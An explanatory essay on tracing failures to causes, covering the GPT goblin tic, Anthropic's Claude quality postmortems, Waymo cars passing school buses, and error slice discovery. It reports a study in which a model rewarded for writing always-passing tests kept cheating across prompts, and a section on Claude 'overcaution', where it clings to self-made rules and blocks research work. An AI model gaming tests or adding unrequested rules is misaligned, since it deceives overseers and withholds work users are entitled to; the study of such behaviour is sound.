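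OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins at the ordinary rate, we would expect mentions to fall by about two-thirds. But retiring the personality tests only whether its prompt triggers the mentions, not how the model learned the habit. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered out examples with creature words. Both changes were sensible repairs, but if the goblins disappear from later models, nobody will know which change was responsible.

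GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even with Nerdy left out of the comparison. So the habit no longer depended on the prompt. Because training had begun without the repair, the rise doesn't show that the repair failed. It is also only weak evidence for the feedback loop, since any other cause that OpenAI had not yet removed would have led to the same rise.

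In Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction that forbids GPT-5.5 to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, according to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*. A better test of OpenAI's explanation would be a model trained from the start without the reward and the creature examples, but the company published its account too early to include one. Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of verbal tics in models current in October 2026.

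That month Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reported experiments on small open models that come closer to the missing test. They trained models to imitate answers that always mentioned a goblin, with a fixed system prompt in front of every example. One of the prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. Then they counted goblins under the training prompt and under others. These are averages over three training prompts:

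| Goblin training | Answers with a goblin, under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With the prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without any prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| First without, then with the prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The first row counts against the simplest version of OpenAI's explanation, since a goblin habit learned under one prompt hardly appeared under others. The last row fits the feedback loop better. Once a model had learned the habit without a prompt, more goblin training under a particular prompt also raised the rate under other prompts, from 46.4% to 68.0%. In ChatGPT, recycled examples without the Nerdy prompt could have had the same effect as that earlier training.

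Zhao and colleagues explain the difference by a default persona, the ordinary helpful assistant that influences a model's answers under every prompt. In their account, training changes this persona when the training prompt is close to it, and otherwise mostly changes how the model behaves under that prompt. When they trained one model to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the habit did spread, with goblins appearing in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others.

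They also tested the idea by teaching a model, before the goblin training, to respond under the nerdy prompt as it would without one. The gap between the goblin rate under the nerdy prompt and the rate elsewhere then shrank from 61.9 to 51.3 percentage points. This was the predicted direction, but most of the gap remained. The same preparation reduced the gap for sycophancy much more, from 26.0 to 5.6 points.

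These models learned goblins by imitation, while ChatGPT's habit reportedly began with a reward. The closest evidence on rewards comes from another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which a model could earn full marks on coding problems by writing its own test that always passed. They trained it under a prompt that described an expert programmer. Afterwards, it cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt, and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to cheat. Before training, it had never cheated in any of these conditions. A rewarded habit can therefore spread far beyond the prompt used in training. However, Zhao and colleagues did not try rewarding goblins, and an expert programmer is probably closer to a model's ordinary manner than a nerdy mentor is.

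## Complaints about Claude: three causes behind one symptom

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began to report that its answers had got worse, a vaguer complaint than those about flattery or goblins, which named a specific habit. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reported the same in March 2026. Anthropic eventually found three causes for each wave of complaints, all in the software around the model rather than in its trained weights.

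### Three faults in August 2025

Claude runs on three kinds of chips, including Google's TPUs. Customers reach it through Anthropic's own service or the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025, the complaints came from three faults that overlapped in time.

On 5 August a routing error began sending some short requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long ones, and those servers gave worse answers. The error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

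On 25 August, a wrong setting on the TPU servers began giving high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. The error affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

On 26 August, new code for choosing tokens triggered a fault in the TPU compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Anthropic confirmed that this fault affected the small model Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it also affected Opus 3 and Sonnet 4.

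### Why many users noticed nothing

Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had answered a request, the same server would probably answer the follow-ups. Suppose 1,000 people send 50 requests each, and 16% of all requests go to the wrong servers. If each request were routed independently, nearly everyone would get around 8 weaker answers and have a similar mild complaint. With perfectly sticky routing, 160 people would get 50 weaker answers each and say that Claude had become much worse, while the other 840 would get none and say it was working fine. The real routing was somewhere between these extremes.

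This also makes the 30% figure hard to interpret. Even without any stickiness, if only 0.8% of requests were misrouted, a person who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of at least one weaker answer. In a Hacker News discussion of *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), one user called a single degraded message "basically nothing" and wished Anthropic had published the full distribution. Another suspected that the 30% was a share of all subscribers, including people who hardly used the product, which would mean the share was higher among active users. A count of how many users had one bad message, ten or a hundred would have settled much of this argument.

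### A correct explanation that exposed another fault

Claude's software chooses a token by ranking the candidates by probability, keeping the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99, and drawing one of those at random. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most likely token at temperature 0, and engineers added a workaround.

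Losing that token can make the output much worse. Suppose that after "The capital of France is" a model gives "Paris" a probability of 97%, "the" 2% and "located" 1%. If "Paris" is missing, the software has to sample from the other two and will pick "the" about two times in three.

The engineers later found that the model computed its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler carried out some steps in 32 bits because that was faster. Different parts of the calculation could then give different tokens the highest probability, and the most likely token could drop out. The new code of 26 August removed this mismatch. The engineers believed this fixed the root cause, so they also removed the December workaround.

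The mismatch was real, but a second fault could also drop the token. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely candidates, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely of them. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results, and the workaround had been hiding this. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

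Evidence that a cause is real doesn't show that it is the only one. Before removing the workaround, the engineers could have compared the approximate method with an exact one across many batch sizes. Anthropic later wrote a short program that failed on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors. The company also switched to the exact method, which by then was hardly slower.

The evidence also varies by model. Anthropic observed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and had user reports consistent with it for Opus 3. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but removed the new code there as a precaution. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes an earlier notice that a bug with nearly the same dates "affected" both Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. If that bug was the compiler fault, the later review was more careful in what it claimed about Sonnet 4.

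### How three faults can look like one decline

The invented figures below show complaints about two models, each running on two kinds of chips. Each of the four combinations of model and chip handles 1,000 requests a week and normally gets ten complaints.

| Week | Model A, chip 1 | Model A, chip 2 | Model B, chip 1 | Model B, chip 2 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
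| 2 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| 4 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

The last column alone shows a bad month with some ups and downs. The other columns show model A failing on chip 1 for three weeks, chip 2 causing trouble for both models in week 3, and model B failing on chip 1 in week 5.

Splitting by model alone would not be enough, because model A's totals of 20, 40, 50, 40, 20 and 20 look like a single fault that grew and then faded. Pooled figures can also make a good repair look useless. If an engineer fixes model A at the end of week 4, just as model B breaks, total complaints still rise from 60 to 70, and the engineer may well undo the fix.

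Anthropic's real faults were harder to separate. In the last days of August, Sonnet 4 had both the routing error and the wrong TPU setting, and possibly the compiler fault, so the date and model were not enough to identify the cause of a bad answer. The platform would have helped, since neither TPU fault affected Bedrock or Vertex AI. Of the three, only the routing error could explain a bad Sonnet 4 answer on Bedrock. A Thai greeting in an answer pointed to faulty token selection.

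Splitting the data into smaller groups brings back the problem of accidental patterns. Five models on three platforms over 30 days make 450 groups, and if each had a 5% chance of looking bad by accident, about 22 would. A record of recent changes narrows the search to a few dates. Anthropic had such records, but it says it had no clear way to connect complaints to them. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately suspected that day's load-balancing change.

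### Three product changes in spring 2026

The complaints about Claude Code had a similar pattern. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, lists three changes:

| Change | Dates | Models | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude seemed less intelligent |
| Repeated deletion of old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
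| Limits on the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

The first change was deliberate. At high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, so Anthropic made medium effort the default. Users could switch back to high, but most stayed on medium.

The second cause was a bug. When a user returned after more than an hour, the software was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, to make resuming faster. Instead it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The deletions also forced the system to reprocess text it would otherwise have kept in a cache. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that usage limits ran out too quickly.

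The third change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop with the instruction in place for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

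A drop in one test out of many could be due to chance, although that is less likely because it appeared in two models. Anthropic doesn't say how many tests it ran or how many tasks each one had. If 3% means a fall from 80% to 77% of tasks solved, a test would need roughly 2,900 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. Giving both versions the same tasks would reduce that number.

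Anthropic reversed the three changes on different dates, which is more informative than OpenAI's rollback of everything at once after the flattery episode. The staggered dates also allow a check that Anthropic has not published. None of the three changes was in force from 11 to 15 April, so complaints should have fallen on those days, except from users who had not yet installed the repaired version. If complaints stayed high, the list of causes is incomplete.

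### What the tests missed and the users supplied

A general benchmark could hardly have detected the routing error in its early weeks. If a misrouted request was 20 percentage points more likely to fail, and 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the overall failure rate would rise by 0.16 points. A 1,000-question test with an 80% success rate has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. A larger test would not have helped if its questions never passed through the faulty routing. According to Anthropic, a damaged version can also pass tests because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

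In 2026 many employees used a different build of Claude Code from the one customers had. Two unrelated experiments also hid the deletion bug inside the company. One changed how messages queued on an internal server. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and it got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Finding and confirming it took more than a week.

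Anthropic says its tests had shown "slightly lower intelligence" at the lower, medium effort setting, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* counts this setting among the problems that internal tests failed to catch. The company knew about this drawback and misjudged how much users would mind.

Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the investigation in 2025. They restrict when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't see the answers people were complaining about. When a user submits a conversation, engineers can read the exact text and see the date and model. In its 2026 review, Anthropic credits the people who submitted conversations or posted reproducible examples online with making the repairs possible.

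### Five transcripts and a wrong turn

Good examples can still lead to a doubtful explanation. Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 Claude Code session files and, according to InfoQ, found that Claude was doing less research before editing code and reasoning less deeply. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that one recent change had only hidden the reasoning from view. Saved transcripts would no longer contain that reasoning, which could distort the analysis.

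According to the audit, reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February. Cherny named two changes that might have contributed. The model began adjusting its own thinking time on 9 February, and the default effort became medium in early March. The second change came too late to explain a fall in February.

When users insisted that the problem persisted at high effort, Cherny asked for feedback IDs, and one user supplied five. After reading the transcripts, Cherny reported that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up details such as a software version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested switching off the feature that let Claude decide how long to think.

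Cherny did not report how often Claude skipped its reasoning and still got the answer right, so the comparison does not give a failure rate for skipped reasoning. Trying the suggested workaround was a rough causal test, and the results conflicted. The user who had sent the transcripts still got poor answers, while another reported a huge improvement, and neither gave a failure rate.

Other faults may also have interfered. Cherny's first reply still described medium effort as the default, and if the exchange took place in early April, the deletion bug was active too. Turning off one cause while another is still active can make a correct explanation look wrong. Anthropic's final review doesn't list the thinking feature among the causes.

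### Users' criticism of the response

Many users were as angry about Anthropic's replies as about the faults. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users said they felt "gaslit", and several cancelled their subscriptions. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need information during an incident, not only a detailed explanation weeks later.

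The users were right that something had changed, but this doesn't confirm every figure or theory that circulated. Nolan cites a security executive whose team measured a 47% drop in code quality, and a Veracode test in which Opus 4.7 introduced vulnerabilities in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. The Veracode result is hardly evidence of a decline, and it compares two models rather than the same product before and after the changes.

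Many people suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had weakened Claude to save money. A commenter who claimed to have written the audit said the company varied the amount of thinking with server load. Anthropic denied deliberately degrading its models but acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure. The technical findings can't establish the motive, because the company could have made the same change to cut delays or to cut costs.

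One user also claimed that the length limits were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them, and got better results from a script that counteracted them. This only weakly supports Anthropic's diagnosis, because the script targeted five problems at once and nobody reported how many failures there were, though InfoQ treats it as confirmation.

### "Sabotage" in November 2026

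The most recent complaints already include a proposed cause. On 24 November 2026, the developer Pietro Schirano wrote that Claude sabotages machine-learning research "at every stage". *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude to sabotage work, and that some reports looked like "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it made for itself during a long task.

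Users had some reason for suspicion. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with hidden safeguards that made it less effective at certain AI research, then withdrew the policy and apologised. It openly limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills during training. A poor result could therefore come from that limit, overcaution, a hard task or an ordinary mistake. Schirano noted that Claude would admit a mistake when challenged, but Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, points out that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything.

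*Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026) reports a small experiment on one possible cause. Claude Code had to speed up programs for graphics chips under three different prompts. The first gave no extra information, the second said the code would become training data for a new model, and the third also said that no human would review the work. In the initial run, the quality of the programs fell by 25% across these prompts, but in a larger rerun the gap was smaller and statistically inconclusive. Claude also did more work across the prompts, and this increase was more consistent than the drop in quality.

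In a second task, Claude repaired a planted bug in a small training program. It took 5.7 turns on average instead of 4.8, and every run found the same fix. These results fit extra checking better than sabotage, but the repair may have been too easy to reveal a difference in quality. The experiment also can't test the limits Anthropic set in training, because those would apply whatever the prompt said about the code's purpose.

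"Overcaution" describes a failure mode, but the evidence so far that it caused these particular complaints is weak. Anthropic advises affected users to have Claude review and remove the rules it made for itself, which suggests a test. Running the same tasks many times with and without those rules would show how many of the failures they cause.

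## Waymo cars and stopped school buses: explained, corrected and repeated

In autumn 2025, driverless taxis from Waymo, an Alphabet company, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo found a cause and updated the software in every affected car by 17 November, but by the end of March its cars had passed at least seven more stopped buses in Austin, Texas.

An American school bus has flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out from the driver's side. While the bus shows these signals, other drivers must stop and wait.

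### One video from Atlanta

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta pulled out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, close to children who were getting off. A video of the incident reached the news, and on 17 October the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that oversees vehicle recalls, opened an investigation.

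NHTSA's opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists this one incident. But Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already happened. That was a sensible guess, though mileage is a poor measure of exposure here because most miles don't involve a stopped school bus.

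Waymo's first explanation covered only the Atlanta car, which the company said could not see the bus's lights or stop sign from its position, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. This is plausible for a car on the bus's right, since the sign is on the left. The explanation also implies that a car with a clear view of the signals should wait.

The Atlanta story prompted the Austin school district to search footage from its own bus cameras. Its drivers had reported nothing about Waymo, the district's assistant police chief says in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The cameras had recorded 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November. In one, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district now knew that the same kind of failure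 kept happening, but it didn't know how many times Waymo's cars had stopped properly for its buses.

### The cause Waymo found

Waymo programs its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release of 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. A car waiting at a stopped bus could then conclude that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and it would drive on to clear the way. The release reached most cars in mid-September, and the first event that Waymo traced to it happened on 22 September. (The report doesn't make clear whether this was the Atlanta car.)

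Waymo's engineers found this behaviour in October while studying "increased rates" of cars passing buses. They must have had a denominator to calculate those rates, but the recall report doesn't include it.

The explanation is specific and would account for a car that stops and then leaves too early, but it probably doesn't account for all the failures. Waymo tied 12 citations to this cause, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then, so at least seven were apparently not on Waymo's list. The explanation also doesn't cover cars that didn't stop for the bus at all, which appear in some of the district's videos, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

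Waymo installed the new software in stages between 5 and 17 November. On 5 November it assured Austin ISD that updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied in a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that five violations had happened since 5 November and that the updates were "clearly not working as intended".

The five violations are stronger evidence against the assurance than against the updated software. All of them happened by 14 November, when some cars were still waiting for the update. If all five cars had the old software, the violations are no evidence against the fix.

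The staged release was also a chance to test the explanation. For almost two weeks, cars with the old and new software drove on the same days, and perhaps on the same streets. Comparing how often each group passed a stopped bus, per bus encountered, would have come close to a proper intervention. It would still have left some doubt about the cause, because the release also contained other improvements for school buses. Waymo reports "successful validation" before the release but doesn't describe it.

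Waymo filed the recall, for 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. According to Waymo's report, the recall formally documented the November software update and involved no further changes to the cars. The district later complained of violations after both the update and the recall, but by Waymo's account these were a single repair.

### Violations after the fix

No single public list covers the whole period in Austin, but the separate reports fit together:

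| Period | Known violations in Austin | Software |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 5 November 2025 | 14 | Before the fix |
| 6 to 17 November | 5 | Fix partly installed |
| 18 November to 14 January 2026 | 6 | Fix in all affected cars |
| 15 January to 31 March | 1 | Fix in all affected cars |

The first of the six came on 1 December, when a car passed a bus whose red lights had been on for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall* adds cases on 11, 12 and 19 December and 12 January, and federal investigators list one on 14 January. These bring the total to 25, matching the number of tickets The Texas Tribune (2026) reported on 9 March. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports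 the last known case, on 25 March.

Austin recorded about 1.5 violations a week before the fix was complete, and six in the roughly eight weeks afterward. School holidays probably took up three of those weeks. At the old rate, we would expect about eight violations in the remaining five or so weeks, and chance alone would produce six or fewer about a third of the time. We can't tell from these figures whether the fix helped somewhat or did nothing.

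The gap in tickets after 14 January is harder to attribute to chance. If the Tribune's count was up to date, Waymo went more than seven weeks without a ticket in Austin, when even the lower rate would have led to about eight. Something seems to have improved two months after the fix meant to solve the problem. The cause could have been later software, different handling of buses by Waymo's remote staff, or fewer trips near buses. Waymo was also working with the district to collect data on the buses' light patterns, which suggests that it suspected a problem recognising the signals.

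Waymo said in January that it had seen "material improvement", according to a statement quoted in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* by Koopman, a safety researcher. It added that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. The crash figure doesn't measure how often the cars pass stopped school buses, which they can do many times without hitting anyone. Koopman objected that Waymo was choosing to leave children in avoidable danger.

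The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Waymo declined, saying its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In 2026, after trouble in construction zones, it did restrict driving on freeways "until the root causes could be identified", as Waymo (2026) told NHTSA in another recall report. Such a restriction works however many causes there are and whatever they are. But Waymo loses business, and passengers who switch to human drivers are not necessarily safer.

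### The federal review of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a second investigation, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix was complete.

This shows that the fix did not end the problem, but the fix may still have worked fairly well. Suppose the cars passed two buses a week for the 13 weeks before 17 November, and the fix then halved the rate. They would have passed 26 buses before the fix and would pass 35 in the next 35 school weeks, so 57% of the incidents would come after the fix.

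Outsiders can't do the real calculation because NHTSA marked the total as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. The agency's public summary lists only eight citations from the Austin district, and Bot Mutiny could not explain the difference from the district's 19. If NHTSA did count all 19, a majority after the fix would mean at least 20 later incidents, and only seven are known from Austin. The rest would have to come from other cities, and Atlanta's schools recorded six violations in all.

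Waymo says it has received no citations since March, which agrees with the Austin reports. That would be good news, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a stopped school bus without getting a citation.

### Who counts the buses

NHTSA had asked for the missing denominator almost a year earlier. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December 2025, NHTSA told Waymo to state for each vehicle "the number of times that the vehicle has encountered a stopped school bus". It also asked which software each car was running during each incident, information needed to interpret the five violations in November.

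The closest thing to a public figure is the "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" that Waymo's safety chief mentioned, according to Education Week (2026). That number covers every city where Waymo drives, so we can't divide Austin's 1.5 violations a week by it to get Austin's failure rate. If it means 3,000 encounters, the rate in Austin was 0.5% if a tenth of them happened there, or 0.1% if half did.

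Waymo also claims that its cars now do better around school buses than human drivers. The district had mailed more than 6,700 citations for passing buses since August, and Waymo had received 19, or about 0.28% of that number. Whether this supports the claim depends on Waymo's share of all the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Waymo's cars received about a quarter as many citations as we would expect if that share was 1%, but nearly three times as many if it was 0.1%.

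The bus cameras can't show what share of encounters involve a violation. They automatically forward footage of suspected violations, as the district explains in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, so a car that waits properly isn't counted. Waymo could count both kinds of encounter with the cameras on its cars. For human drivers, somebody would have to watch a random sample of bus stops and count every vehicle.

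### A wrong answer from Michigan

The most detailed account of a single violation is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. It describes the morning of 12 January.

A school bus had stopped on a wide road in clear weather, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming from the other direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers passed the bus on the far side of the road. The Waymo car then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human driver passed the bus before the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the extended arms, and a driver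 behind it followed.

The recall's explanation doesn't fit this event well. In the NTSB's account, the car left because a person gave it a wrong answer, and nothing indicates that the software treated the car as being in the way. The November software may have fixed the fault Waymo described and still been unable to prevent this violation. With the hidden signals in Atlanta, there are now three proposed causes for one symptom, the same number as in each wave of complaints about Claude.

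We can't yet call the assistant's answer the root cause, because we don't know what the assistant could see, how long they had to decide, or whether the car's own software had recognised the stop arms. The violation would also not have happened if the car had stayed stopped while a stop arm was out, regardless of the assistant's answer. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

### How accident investigations work

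The NTSB collects physical evidence, recordings and interviews, and lets the organisations involved, here Waymo and the school district, take part as "parties". A preliminary report gives the first facts. The board later votes on a probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot issue fines or order recalls. The final report may take 12 to 24 months, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

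Hospitals and companies use a smaller version called root-cause analysis. A team works out the order of events, asks why each step happened, and keeps asking until it reaches something the organisation can change. For 12 January, the team might first ask why the car passed the bus. It did so because the assistant said the signals were off. The assistant may have said that because the picture was unclear, and the team could then ask why the car relied on an unclear picture. Each answer suggests a different repair, such as retraining the assistant, improving the video or changing the rule that let the car go. The method has no natural stopping point, and a team tends to stop at a cause it knows how to fix.

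Health researchers have had decades to study root cause analysis. In *The problem with root cause analysis* (2017), Peerally and colleagues argue that the method has potential but that health care adopted it without much of what makes it work in aviation. Its name encourages teams to look for one cause when there are usually several. Hospital staff often carry out the analysis in a hurry and with little training, and many of the resulting actions are weak, such as reminders to be careful. Each investigation also tends to look at one incident in one hospital, so the same accident can happen again at another. The paper draws on earlier studies and examples, not on a trial comparing hospitals with and without the method.

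Some of these objections hardly apply to Waymo. It changed its software, which is a far stronger fix than a reminder, and the change reached every affected car in 12 days. Its engineers also studied a group of events. The objection about a single cause applies much more. Waymo's recall report carefully explains one mechanism, but five days before filing it, the company had told the public that its fixes were sufficient. The evidence supported a narrower claim, that the fixes should prevent violations caused by that mechanism.

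### What one good investigation can do

Investigators had to go through one event step by step to find that a human was part of the failure. That finding gave Waymo something specific to check in the other events. A count of violations could not have revealed the question sent to Michigan, because twenty-five tickets look much the same whether the car failed to see the lights, decided it was in the way or received bad advice.

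An investigation can also justify a general conclusion without a large sample if it uncovers a mechanism that many systems share. Waymo's cars ran the same software, so once engineers had traced the faulty rule in a few events, they had good reason to believe it was in every car. In its recall report, Waymo estimated that 100% of the 3,067 vehicles had the defect. Finding out how often the rule caused a violation still required counting.

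Waiting for statistics would have been a poor policy because no child had been hurt, so injury figures would have shown nothing wrong. The Atlanta video showed a single event, with no count of how often Waymo cars encountered stopped school buses, but it was enough to start the search that found the violations in Austin.

### What collections of incidents can measure

Many industries ask staff to report accidents and near misses to a central system. In *The problem with incident reporting* (2016), Macrae argues that health care copied the most visible part of aviation's system, collecting reports, but paid too little attention to investigating them. Macrae considers reports useful for noticing new risks but poor measures of a hospital's safety. A ward with many reports may be dangerous, or its staff may take reporting seriously. In Austin, an extreme example, bus drivers reported no Waymo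 violations while the cameras on their buses recorded 19.

Public collections of AI failures have the same weakness. The AI Incident Database gathers cases of harm or near-harm involving AI, largely from news reports. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56.4% more than for 2023. AI may have become more dangerous, but the count can rise even when the failure rate doesn't. If people used AI twice as much in 2024 and journalists reported the same share of failures, the failure rate fell by 22%. If use stayed the same and journalists paid more attention, the rate may not have changed.

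The count also depends on what the editors treat as one incident. They could record Austin's violations as a single entry about Waymo and school buses, or as 26 entries. The totals are also a bad way to compare companies, because a company whose failures happen in front of cameras will appear more often than one whose failures happen in private conversations.

Such a collection is more useful as a list of things to look for. A school district that reads about Austin can search its own footage, and a rival carmaker can test its cars with a stopped bus. A lack of recorded violations means little until someone has made these checks. When Education Week asked other districts about Waymo, Los Angeles said it had no documented violations around its buses. Austin could have said the same in September 2025, before anyone had looked at the videos.

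## Grouping image-recognition errors: do people draw the right conclusion?

Outsiders who studied Waymo's cars had a few dozen failures and no count of the school buses the cars had stopped for. Developers of image-recognition software usually run it on thousands of photos with known answers, so they have all the successes as well as the failures. But they often can't see what the failures have in common. Some programs sort the failures into groups of similar photos, and a person then says what each group shares. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) checked such conclusions against a wider set of photos in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, and about half held up.

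### How a program groups the errors

This sorting, which researchers call *slice discovery*, is most useful for finding weaknesses that nobody has labelled. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of software that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, and the software can learn to look for the drain instead of the collapse. It then often misses patients who have no drain, which can be fatal. Hospital records may not indicate which X-rays show a drain, so developers can't simply look up the failure rate for patients without one.

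Domino, the program these researchers built, works in three steps. It first turns each image into a vector, a long list of numbers, usually with a model such as CLIP. CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text, gives similar vectors to images with similar content and gives a sentence a vector close to those of the images it describes.

The second step sorts the images into clusters by content and error together. For each image and cluster, Domino computes a score:

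score = P(cluster) × P(vector | cluster) × [P(true label | cluster) × P(software's answer | cluster)]^γ

The program adjusts the clusters until they fit the whole set of images as well as possible. The second factor favours clusters whose images have similar content. The bracket favours clusters whose images have the same kind of result, such as giraffes for which the software answered "no giraffe". A higher γ gives the result more weight relative to the content.

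In the third step, Domino describes each cluster with a phrase. It averages the vectors in the cluster and subtracts the average for the cluster's most common label, so that "giraffe" drops out. Then it picks the phrase whose vector best fits what remains. A person can also ignore the phrase and look at the images that fit the cluster best.

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot, which uses the numbers that the tested software computes for each photo just before it answers. PlaneSpot reduces these numbers to two coordinates, adds the software's confidence as a third, and clusters the resulting points. It then ranks the clusters by failure rate multiplied by number of failures, highest first.

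Both teams tested their programs on software with known weaknesses. Eyuboglu and colleagues set up 1,235 test cases, and Domino found the weak slice in 36% of them. They warn that a program like theirs could give developers a false sense of security about the slices it misses. Plumb and colleagues planted weaknesses by mislabelling training photos, for instance of zebras, so that the software would later fail on zebras. PlaneSpot found 48% of these weaknesses, and Domino found 38%. Neither test measured what a person would conclude from looking at the groups.

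### Fifteen people and 60 groups of photos

Johnson and colleagues, the four researchers who had built PlaneSpot, measured this. They trained a small image model, ResNet-18, to recognise everyday objects, without planting any weaknesses. Then they chose five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they took the top four groups from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot and, for comparison, four groups of randomly chosen failures, which are roughly what a developer sees when scrolling through a list of errors. This made 60 groups.

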